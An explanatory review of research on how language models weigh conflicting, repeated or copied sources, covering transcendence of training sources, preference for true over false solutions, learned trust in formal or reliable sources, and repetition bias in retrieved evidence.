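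They did something close to this in a simpler simulation, where five artificial sources sorted points into ten classes. Each source used a distorted version of the correct rule, with the distortions drawn independently. A model trained on their labels was more accurate than the best source when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Lower temperature also improved the scores of several language models, with up to 7 billion weights, on questions about Wikipedia passages. But that test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text, so it is stronger evidence for the benefit of low temperature than for transcendence.

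Removing scattered errors can produce a better player than any in the data, but Zhang and colleagues caution that this is not evidence that a model can find solutions none of its sources could find.

### Sources that know different things

In practice, sources don't write equally often about every subject. Lawyers, for example, write more about law than chemists do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of equal coverage and distinguishes three ways a model can surpass its sources, which it calls skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization.

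Skill denoising is the voting effect from the chess experiment. Abreu and colleagues tested it with a network of invented facts linking fictional people, places and other things. Each artificial source had a fixed share of the facts right. In every other fact, one name was replaced by another of the same type. The researchers used templates to turn each source's facts into paragraphs, then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the result. With 100 sources that each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. For a typical fact, about 20 sources agreed on the correct name, while the other 80 were spread over many wrong ones. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single source.

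Skill selection applies when people outside a field share a misconception about it, so that their errors don't scatter. A model can still do well if those who know the subject write most of the text about it. For two sources, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that beating both requires

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where r_a(x) is how well a does on question x, and g(a|x) is the probability that a text about x comes from a. On average, then, the better source for a question has to be the one who writes more about it.

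If a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's, each is right 70% of the time averaged over both fields. If each also writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that samples at temperature 1 is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time. The model is more accurate than either of them even though the temperature hasn't been lowered. Zhang and colleagues had ruled this out only for sources who answer every question equally often. The model would be right 70% of the time if the two wrote equally about both fields, and 58% if each wrote 80% of the text in the other's field.

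Agreement here depends on the volume of text rather than the number of people. Ten specialists who write ten articles each outweigh sixty laypeople who each repeat the same mistake once, but they don't outweigh two hundred. In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each source more knowledge of some areas than others. They also varied how closely the sources kept to what they knew. The model came close to perfect accuracy even when each source knew only 1% of the facts, if there were enough sources and they wrote mainly within their expertise.

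In skill generalization, no single source contains the answer, but the model can reach it by combining facts from several. One source might give a person's country of birth and another that country's currency. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts, each of which could be derived from one source's facts, then tested it on two-step questions that needed facts from different sources. The model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing from which names commonly occur together. When it wrote out the intermediate step before answering, it was right more than 60% of the time.

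Agreement adds little to the model's accuracy in this third case, because no source has ever stated the final answer. Writing out the intermediate step turns one hard question into two easier ones that some source could have answered. The results come from invented facts in template sentences, where the experimenters decided exactly what each source knew. In ordinary text, it is much harder to find out whether people mostly write about subjects they know.

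### One correct solution against one wrong one

In a vote, the correct answer wins because it has more support than any single wrong one. In Krestnikov's experiments, neither solution has that advantage. The main training text contains 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. A network that matched these frequencies exactly would give each solution half the probability. If it gives the correct one more than half, the preference has to come from something other than how often each solution to that problem appears.

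The wrong solutions were of two types. In the random version, each solution had its own arbitrary mistake, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11, where the answer should be 2x + 15. In the coherent version, the same false rule applied to every problem of a given type. For example, a(b + c) might always become ab + c, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5. The error is coherent because anyone who knows the rule can predict the wrong answer to a new problem.

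Researchers usually test whether a model prefers the truth by checking whether it gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. But the correct solution can have the higher probability merely because the wrong solutions split the remaining probability among them. For example, a model that can't predict which of ten possible mistakes will appear might give the correct solution 50% and each wrong one 5%. It would then score 100% on the test without favouring truth.

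Krestnikov's remedy is to list every mistake that the program generating the errors could have made, and add up their probabilities:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ_i P(wrong_i))

The neutral value is then 50%, regardless of how many forms the mistake can take. In the main experiment, each problem had an average of 12 possible random mistakes and only one possible coherent mistake. The table gives the results for four network sizes as percentages.

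| Weights | Random errors: correct preferred to the one actual mistake | Random errors: share of correct against all possible mistakes | Coherent errors: share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

The usual test suggests a strong preference for truth at every size. The summed measure shows one only in the largest network, where the correct solution gets 59.0% of the probability, 9 points above neutral. A second set of problems, made with a different program, gave 59.4% at this size. The usual test puts the largest network 37.4 points above neutral, about four times the 9 points from the summed measure.

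Small networks give some probability to wrong solutions even when trained only on correct ones, and the figures add up this probability over many wrong solutions. Their low figures therefore don't mean that they prefer mistakes, and could hide a small preference for the truth. On the second set of problems, which had fewer possible mistakes to add up, this preference appeared in networks with 12 million weights or more.

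The largest network may favour the correct solution when the two are equally common because correct solutions to different problems follow the same rules. Each correct solution then helps the network predict the others, while an arbitrary mistake in one problem doesn't help it predict the next. This would be agreement across problems instead of agreement about one answer. It would also explain why the preference disappeared when the errors were coherent, since the false rule is then as useful for prediction as the true one. The coherent figures are slightly below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the largest network's figure was 49.3%.

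The difference also affected what the networks wrote. Under greedy decoding, the largest network solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors, but only 35.5% after training with coherent ones, although half of the training solutions were correct in both cases. Part of this gap may be the ordinary voting effect, since random errors spread probability across many wrong answers and leave the correct answer as the most likely one.

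### When wrong answers are in the majority

If a coherent error becomes more common than the truth, the networks follow it. Krestnikov varied the proportions with the smallest network, and compared the correct solution with the single wrong one, which is a fair test when only one wrong solution is possible. With the false rule in 60% of the data, the network preferred its answer in 72% of pairs. With 80% of the data, it did so in 90%. (These are percentages of problems, and not probabilities for a given answer. An exact frequency matcher would prefer the more common answer in every pair.)

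Random errors do less damage than their number would suggest. In another test with the 86-million-weight network, each correct solution appeared alongside one, two or four different random mistakes. The correct solution's share of the probability fell from 56.3% to 44.9% and then to 36.1%, but its frequency alone would have given it 50%, 33.3% and 20%. With four mistakes for every correct solution, its share was still nearly twice the expected level. A claim made by a small minority of sources can therefore do fairly well if the sources that contradict it also contradict each other.

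### Errors that a network can predict

Unlike random errors, a coherent error has only one possible form and is easy to predict. Krestnikov separated these two properties by keeping each problem's list of about 17 possible wrong answers the same and changing how one was chosen for the training text. In one condition the choice was random. In another, the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determined how much was added to the correct product. For instance, if the digit 2 meant adding 5, 12 × 7 would come out as 89. A network can learn such a rule even though the wrong answers look varied.

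This test used larger networks, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, and problems that were not in their training data. The table shows the correct answer's share as a percentage, where 50 to 51.3 is neutral.

| How the training text picked the wrong answer | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
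| One false rule for all problems | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| By the last digit of one number | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |

At every size, the correct answer's share was 11 to 13 points lower with the last-digit rule than with random errors. When the choice of wrong answer depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, which is harder to learn, the share was just below neutral. When it depended on all the numbers in a way that the networks never learned, the share was about as high as with random errors. Variety among the wrong answers thus gives little protection if a network can predict which one will appear.

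At 474 million weights, the correct answer was still more likely than the wrong answer that the false rule selected. It had 65.1% of the probability when Krestnikov compared only those two, so the results don't show that the networks learned to prefer the false rule. The correct answer's share fell below 50% only when the other possible mistakes were counted too, which might mean only that the networks were less sure of the correct answer. The random and last-digit conditions also used different problems, so one set may have been easier to learn.

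Consistency doesn't always protect a false rule. In a separate experiment, the false rule added the same fixed amount to the first product in each solution and left all the later steps correct. When the correct solution was compared with a single wrong solution of the same length, it had 55.6% of the probability at 86 million weights and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception, and nobody knows yet which properties besides consistency matter.

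### How far the mathematics results reach

The first version of Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact* was based on the idea that a network that has to store its training text efficiently can store one rule for all the correct solutions, but must memorise each random mistake separately. If this explains the preference for truth, a false rule that takes more information to store should lose more probability. Krestnikov tested this with false rules that needed between 1 and 64 stored numbers. The correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the single actual mistake, as predicted, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against all possible mistakes.

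The latest version withdraws the claims that the preference grows with the complexity of the false rule, that networks of every size prefer the truth over random errors, and that they give coherent errors more than half the probability. Compression remains a possible interpretation, but the experiments don't measure it. These corrections make the remaining results more credible, since Krestnikov found the problem with the usual test by checking the paper's strongest evidence.

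The paper is a single-author preprint about small networks and artificial mathematics. The 59.0% comes from problems that the network had trained on. In a separate experiment with new problems, a network of the same size gave the correct answer only 45.5% against random errors. That figure is too low, however, since even a network trained only on correct answers reached 91.0% on this measure. The type of network may also matter. At about 415 million weights, the newer design gave the correct answer 56.8% and the older one 51.2%, which is hardly distinguishable from neutral. Above a billion weights, Krestnikov trained only two networks per condition.

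Krestnikov also tested ordinary text by replacing names in 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. When the replacements were consistent, so that "France" always became "Japan", networks preferred the true version in only 46% to 49% of pairs, much as they had with coherent errors in mathematics. Random replacements gave no usable result. Even a paragraph with a single name had about 2,800 possible wrong versions, and a network trained only on the true paragraphs gave the correct version less than 6% of the total probability. The method therefore can't yet measure how strongly a network prefers a true statement in ordinary text over many scattered errors.

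## Do models learn which sources to trust during training?

Krestnikov's networks could learn only from the solutions themselves, because the correct and wrong ones shared a format and had no source attached. Ordinary text contains more clues. Newspaper reports, novels and forum posts differ in wording and spelling, and many web pages name their source. A network can use such clues and still only match frequencies within each kind of text, as with the bridge dates. If a newspaper and a novel give different birthplaces for the same person, a network that has learned to prefer the newspaper goes further and gives its version the higher probability even after a plain question that resembles neither text. Saying that a model "trusts" the newspaper means only that it has this preference.

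### A preference for formal text

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Formality is Favored* with 1,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. In each comparison, every person had five biographies in one style and five in another, and the two sets disagreed on every fact. In one newspaper-style text, Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012, but in a novel-style text that opened with "Once upon a time", she was born in Paris in 1803. The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion weights, by training it further on these biographies.

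For each fact they compared two short statements, s_A with the version from style A and s_B with the version from style B. The preference score is the share of the N comparisons in which the model gave A's version the higher probability:

Pr(A, B) = (1/N) Σ 1[p(s_A) > p(s_B)]

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Both versions are equally common in the training text and each has only one alternative, so a model without a preference should score about 50%.

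| Comparison | All five facts | Birth date only | Employer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers over novels | 63.9 | 80.1 | 55.0 |
| Scientific reports over novels | 61.8 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Newspapers over social media | 60.7 | 77.6 | 52.5 |
| Correct over poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 | 54.0 |
| Newspapers over scientific reports | 50.3 | 48.3 | 50.3 |

Birth dates account for much of the effect. Without them, the newspapers' score against social media falls from 60.7% to 56.5%. The pattern also depends on how the test is worded. When Li and colleagues rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel, newspapers still beat novels in 64.8% of comparisons, but the gap was now widest for field of study.

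Other models of similar size also favoured newspapers over social media, with scores from 57.2% for a Chinese model tested in Chinese to 77.3% for the English model Pythia. Larger Pythia models had a stronger preference. When no other text contradicted a fact, LLaMA-2 also learned it faster from newspaper-style and scientific text. The models may therefore have favoured formal text partly because it states facts in a way that is easier to learn, regardless of its reputation.

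### Trust earned by agreement

Li and colleagues propose a different explanation, the consistency hypothesis. They suggest that during pretraining a model learns which features of a text accompany claims that agree with the rest of the data, and that it later favours new claims in texts with those features.

To test this, the researchers invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, so that the sources would have no history. Each biography attributed to a newspaper began with "According to" and the newspaper's name. Some people had one biography from each group, with conflicting facts, plus unattributed biographies that supported one of the two versions. Other people had only the two conflicting biographies, so neither version had a majority, and the researchers measured the preference score on them.

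When the unattributed texts were split 5:5 between the groups, the score was close to 50%. As the split became more uneven in A's favour, the score rose for all five facts. At 9:1 it kept rising until about the tenth pass through the training data and then levelled off. The model also developed a preference when every biography cited "Global News" and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was below or above 1000, so it had learned more than which names to trust.

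The researchers then tried to undo the preference for newspaper style over novel style. With equal support for both styles, the score fell to near 50%, and with 9:1 support for the novels, the preference reversed. Since the styles hadn't changed, ease of learning can't fully explain the original preference.

These experiments show that agreement can create and remove a preference during fine-tuning. They don't show that the preference for newspapers arose that way, because Li and colleagues didn't vary agreement during pretraining. There is little support so far for a simpler explanation, that models learn the preference from what people write about sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted the documents in public training collections that contain both a source's name and the phrase "journalistic standards", and the counts didn't match the models' rankings of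 those sources. But one phrase is a crude measure of reputation, and the models' own training data isn't public.

### When earlier training changes later learning

A model could be trained to predict all documents equally and still let some influence its answers more than others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found such a difference in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, where they fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model on facts about famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases.

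Some training texts were definitions, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", in which "qwerty" is a random tag that stands for a source and "xyz" is an alias for Cleopatra. Others were questions with answers, such as what xyz did (queen). Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, while definitions with a second tag never did. For example, the second tag could appear on a definition of an alias as Socrates when the answers said that person lived in Britain. The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, without any questions about them.

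Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs with different random tags, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. They call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from later text without being designed to. The model predicted the words of both kinds of definition about equally well, so it had learned the unreliable definitions as text but used them less in its answers.

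The researchers also made the tags less reliable. When a tag gave no information about whether a definition fitted the answers, the model relied only on the fit. When the tags were right 95% of the time, a misleading definition with the usually reliable tag influenced the model more than an accurate one with the usually unreliable tag. In the second case, the tag outweighed the evidence in the training questions about the individual alias.

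When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag, which is hard to reconcile with it simply trusting the reliable tag more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this, though the tags ranked as expected when they trained on all the data in a single stage. Perhaps the model discounts an unreliable source more than it credits a reliable one.

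The effect has a partial explanation. Each training example pushes the network's weights in a certain direction, called its gradient. When definitions had the reliable tag, their gradients were more similar in direction to those of the matching questions, even for definitions the model hadn't yet trained on, so learning such a definition would also improve the answers. The effect weakened when the network averaged over more examples before each adjustment, as this explanation predicts, but performance in general also got worse. These results come from toy data, and the effect first became noticeable in models with a billion weights.

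### Truthful sources as a group

No source is right about everything, so to prefer reliable text in general, a model would have to link sources that are reliable on different subjects. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that such sources share features, perhaps a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and that a model learns to represent them as a group. They call this group a truthful persona. Given a prompt, the model would infer which persona fits and continue the text as that persona would.

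Joshi and colleagues draw part of their evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on truthful answers to 80% of the questions. On the rest, its share of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4% when scored by another model, and from 31.7% to 58.0% when scored by people. Training on untruthful answers had the opposite effect, and the same amount of training on ordinary quiz questions brought no improvement. The researchers argue that the model must have switched personas, because a fact about blood types can't teach it anything about the weather.

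The model might also have learned to say "no" more often. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, many of these questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score from 54.2% to 59.4%, an increase within the margin of error.

They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal state, to predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. It did better than chance. But Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, note the common criticism that such probes may detect how widely people hold a belief instead of whether it is true.

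In a further experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on equations from invented sources. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, one of which was randomly chosen to count as true. In one version of the data, some sources used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time and others at most 20%. For an operator they had never seen a source use, the networks gave true answers if the source had been truthful about other operators and false answers if it had been untruthful. In another version, each source was truthful about different operators, so there was no truthful group. Here the networks gave false answers even for the most truthful source, because the source it most resembled was wrong about the new operator.

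The networks had thus learned which sources resemble each other across subjects, but they could not have learned which group was right, because the researchers assigned the label "true" at random and never included it in the training text. If the researchers had swapped the labels, the same data would have produced the same network, but the answers it favoured for those sources would have been labelled "untruthful".

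### Source labels in pretraining

Developers can also supply information about sources directly. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts each document's web address before its text and removes the addresses near the end of training, so that the model also works without them. This sped up pretraining by as much as 33%. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched the average score across nine tasks of a standard model trained on 100 billion. Labels for a document's educational quality, topic or format made no noticeable difference.

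The result for quality labels makes it doubtful that web addresses help by indicating reliability. They may instead help by narrowing down a page's subject and style. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only detailed labels speed up training, and suggests that these labels help a model represent a text's topic. The benefit may not extend to short questions. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not short ones, because models trained with labels were worse at inferring the type of text from a few words.

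These experiments measured training speed and performance on tasks. They didn't test which claim a model adopts when two labelled sources contradict each other, so they can't show whether source labels would reduce consensus bias.

### Reliability and conformity

If models do learn to trust sources that agree with the rest of the text, the value of that trust depends on how often the majority is right. Suppose that a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability a, that the majority of other texts is right with probability m, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

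P(agreement) = am + (1 − a)(1 − m)

If the majority is right 90% of the time, a source that is 95% accurate agrees with it on 86% of questions, and a source that is 60% accurate agrees on 58%. Agreement then works well as a filter for careless text. On a subject where the majority is right only 30% of the time, the better source agrees on 32% of questions and the worse one on 46%. The less accurate source agrees more often whenever the majority is right less than half the time, so a model that learned which sources to trust from such a subject alone would favour the less accurate one.

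However, trust learned on one subject can carry over to another, which limits the damage when most sources are wrong. Suppose ten sources all answer 90 questions correctly, but on ten other questions nine of them share a misconception and only the tenth, a specialist, is right. The specialist agrees with the majority 90% of the time, and the others always do. If a model weighted sources in proportion to agreement, the specialist's answer to a disputed question would get 0.9/9.9, or 9.1%, of the probability, compared with 10% under plain frequency matching. Being outnumbered therefore lowers the probability of the specialist's answer far more than reduced trust does, though trust would matter more under a steeper weighting.

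A dissenting source can lose more influence if the model weighs text by features that many sources share. An accurate post with poor spelling may lose influence because other poorly spelled posts contain mistakes, as the accurate definitions with the unreliable tag did in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment. A mistaken claim in formal prose may gain influence because other formal prose is accurate.

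An experiment that separates reliability from conformity would need a source that most other texts contradict but that other evidence in the training data shows to be right. None of these experiments has one. In Li and colleagues' design, agreement is the only measure of a source's quality. Krasheninnikov and colleagues come closer, because they count a definition as reliable if it helps predict different facts about a person, not if other texts repeat it. But their training data doesn't include a majority of texts that contradict the reliable definitions.

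*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) measures quality without using agreement. It trained three models to choose whichever of two products better met a customer's request, and gave the products invented sources. If a source had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose it 70–75% of the time when both products met the request equally well. If it had the better product in 20%, they chose it 25–29% of the time. The same type of training removed an existing preference for Amazon over other shops when Amazon and the other shops had the better product equally often.

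Models can therefore learn a source's track record when developers tell them which choices were right, but ordinary pretraining doesn't provide that feedback. A track record is also of little use if a model ignores it, and *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that bigger and newer models were no better at accounting for the reliability of sources named in a prompt. The product experiment contained no majority opinion for a reliable source to contradict. To test this case directly, researchers could invent a source that nine out of ten other texts contradict, but whose claims correctly predict further facts in the training data, then measure whether the model believes that source about something new.

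## Can a model tell independent confirmation from repetition?

If nine texts contradict a reliable source, the strength of their evidence depends on whether nine people reached the same conclusion separately or eight of them copied the ninth. Ten copies of one report are no stronger evidence than the original. If a journalist takes most of a story from a news agency but interviews one more witness, the new version adds more evidence than a copy would, but less than a separate report.

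### What ten related reports are worth

Suppose ten guidebooks each estimate the length of a bridge. Their errors all have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have the correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The average of n such estimates has the variance

σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates has the variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

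m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the ten guidebooks count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. A hundred would count as 1.98, and adding more would never bring the total to 2, since m approaches 1/ρ as n grows. At ρ = 1, any number of copies counts as one.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit the formula to the decision theorists Clemen and Winkler. It assumes normally distributed errors that are equally variable and equally correlated, so it suits numerical estimates better than yes-or-no claims. For yes-or-no claims, Shao and colleagues calculated exact values for three reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. If all three agree and the correlation is 0.3, they are worth 1.70 independent reports, compared with 1.88 under the formula. The second report adds about half as much as the first, and the third adds less than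 a fifth as much. If one of the three disagrees, together they are worth a single report.

These calculations require knowing how the sources depend on each other, which their texts may not reveal. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) proves that if two histories of copying could have produced the same texts, no method that uses only the texts can always tell which one happened. For instance, two identical accounts of a speech might come from two reporters who were in the room, or from one reporter and a copyist.

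Copying is common in the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) compared 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample covered only about 28% of the collection and would have missed the matching article for many copies. They labelled 150 of the linked pairs with the help of an AI assistant and checked some of the labels themselves. Of these pairs, 52 were agency stories and 40 came from newspapers with the same owner. Another 27 shared only standard text, such as a login page, and were not copies.

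### Repeated text or additional sources

Chatbots that search the web put the pages they find into the prompt, so copies can reach a model even if developers removed them from its training text. To test how models respond, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion weights, pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and other things. The tables in each pair contradicted each other on one fact, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the answers' probabilities changed.

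Most models favoured government agencies, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media accounts last. The researchers then gave a social media claim extra support against a government agency in three different ways:

| Support for the social media claim | New source? | Text repeated? | Average shift in preference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | Yes | Yes | 33.9 |
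| Two accounts named above one table | Yes | No | 6.2 |
| One account, with its table shown twice | No | Yes | 30.0 |

When the table appeared twice, every model preferred the social media claim, even if both copies named the same account. This is repetition bias, since the second copy adds no source. When two accounts shared one table, the models generally stayed with the government agency. Most of the 33.9-point shift therefore seems to come from the repeated text, and little from the second account. (Two accounts with identical tables may have copied each other, so even a genuine second name is weak evidence here.)

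Splitting evidence into more pieces can increase its influence on a model even when nothing is repeated. Liu and colleagues gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence for one side of a question, either as one record or as four. Splitting the record raised the models' preference for that side by 10 to 33 points. The effect had the same direction in a control where the prompts matched in length and number of labelled slots. A search tool that cuts one web page into several results could therefore accidentally give that page extra influence.

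Schuster and colleagues tried telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and disregard repetition. This weakened the bias, but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking of sources. They then retrained Gemma 3, in its version with 4 billion weights. An unchanged copy of the model acted as a teacher, and a second copy, the student, learned to match the teacher's answer probabilities by reducing this penalty:

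0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's answers to ordinary prompts the same as before. The second penalises the student if showing a table twice changes its answer.

Combined with a prompt about credibility, the retraining cut repetition bias by up to 79.2%. The largest reduction came in conflicts between a government agency and a claim with no source, where the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The retrained model also kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. Its retraining covered only newspapers and private individuals, so what it learned carried over to other types of source.

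But the student learned to ignore a repeated table, which is easier than working out where a claim came from. After training, it also treated accounts with separate tables more like accounts that shared a table. A model trained this way might discount the agreement between two people who had established the same fact independently.

The researchers retrained only this one small model. In all their main tests, the models had to choose between two equally plausible versions of an invented fact without reasoning first. A model that could reason first, or that knew something about the subject, might respond differently.

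### Paraphrases against distinct documents

Real search results usually repeat a claim in different words. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested how models respond to such repetition with GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Each question has about nine passages from the web. Naphade recorded each model's answer without any documents, then added up to ten passages that opposed it. The passages came from different web pages in one condition and were paraphrases of a single page in the other.

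| Model | Answers changed by distinct passages | Passages needed | Answers changed by paraphrases | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 (smaller version) | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed every model's answers more often than distinct passages did, but it took more paraphrases on average to change an answer. With Llama, distinct passages changed more answers when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. The average number of documents needed is based only on questions where the answer changed, so it covers different questions for paraphrases and distinct passages. Part of the difference in that average may come from difficult questions whose answers only paraphrases changed.

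Surprisingly, ten paraphrases of one page outweigh ten different pages, but repetition may not be the whole reason. Many of the web passages are poor evidence. One that Naphade prints, for a question about diamond mining, is just a bibliography entry. A language model also wrote the paraphrases, and Schuster and colleagues cite earlier research in which models favoured text generated by language models. A fairer test would compare ten paraphrases of one passage with one paraphrase of each of ten passages. Even then, passages from different websites could share a source.

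The pattern weakened when the prompt started with one passage on each side. Models then changed their answers less often, and additional paraphrases lost their effect sooner than additional distinct passages. But only Llama showed this consistently, and paraphrases still sometimes had a stronger effect than distinct passages on smaller models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning moved the average probability by less than half a point, but the request came after the model had answered, so this is weak evidence about models that reason first.

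### The illusory truth effect

Naphade and Schuster et al. both compare their findings to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. *CogBias* (2026) summarises one explanation, that repetition makes a statement easier to process and people mistake this ease for truth. The effect occurs even with statements people know to be false.

The resemblance in behaviour does not show that the cause is the same. The resemblance also varies between models. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) compared the effect of repetition on ratings of truth with its effect on ratings of importance, interest and sentiment. Repetition raised Gemma 3 4B's truth ratings more than its other ratings, as the illusory truth effect would predict. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's truth ratings by 1.01 points but its importance ratings by 1.18, which looks more like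 a general preference for familiar statements. It had no significant effect on the truth ratings of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model.

### Newer models and the origin of a report

Metales and colleagues gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, along with reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the percentage of claims the models accepted. Without any reports, the models accepted almost none.

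| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 44 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 50 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 100 | 0 |

The two small models accepted claims far more often after three copies of a report than after one, and a note that the copies shared a source made no significant difference. Both accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, and the reason is unclear. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually accepted a claim after one report, so repetition had little room to raise its acceptance rate.

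Gemini 2.5 Pro responded differently. It accepted 64% of the claims after a single report and not significantly more after three copies, but it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. When a note identified the copies as one source, it rejected every claim, whereas a model that counted the three copies as one should have stayed near 64%. The note seems to have worked as a warning, and it also led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject every true claim about invented people.

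*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) separates the effects of repeated text, an additional speaker and new evidence. In its scenarios, messengers pass on records made by observers, and the prompt states which record each message came from. The researchers changed one feature at a time and measured the increase, in percentage points, in how often a model chose the conclusion that the messages supported.

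| Model | Repeating one message | Giving the repeat to a second speaker | Basing it on a separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

A separate record, the only change that added evidence, produced the largest shift in the expected direction in all five models. Repetition still had an effect on Claude Opus 4.7, but it made GPT-6 Sol less likely to choose the repeated conclusion. The effect of a separate record also depended on the scenario, falling to 0.7 points for GPT-6 Sol in another set of scenarios that also varied the observers' track records and the quality of the evidence.

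Shao and colleagues went further and gave the models enough information to calculate the right probability. Each prompt contained six yes-or-no reports from two sources and stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave a probability within 0.001 of the exact answer for all but one or two of 2,976 problems. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three fully dependent reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones instead of 1. GPT-6 Luna often repeated the starting probability as if it had received no reports. Opus and Sol had reasoning switched on and the other two did not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the model.

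Telling Haiku to count each source only once nearly eliminated its errors when reports from the same source were fully dependent. The same instruction made Opus and Sol worse when the reports were independent despite sharing a source. Both models had been weighing the evidence correctly, but the instruction led them to ignore useful evidence, and their average squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044.

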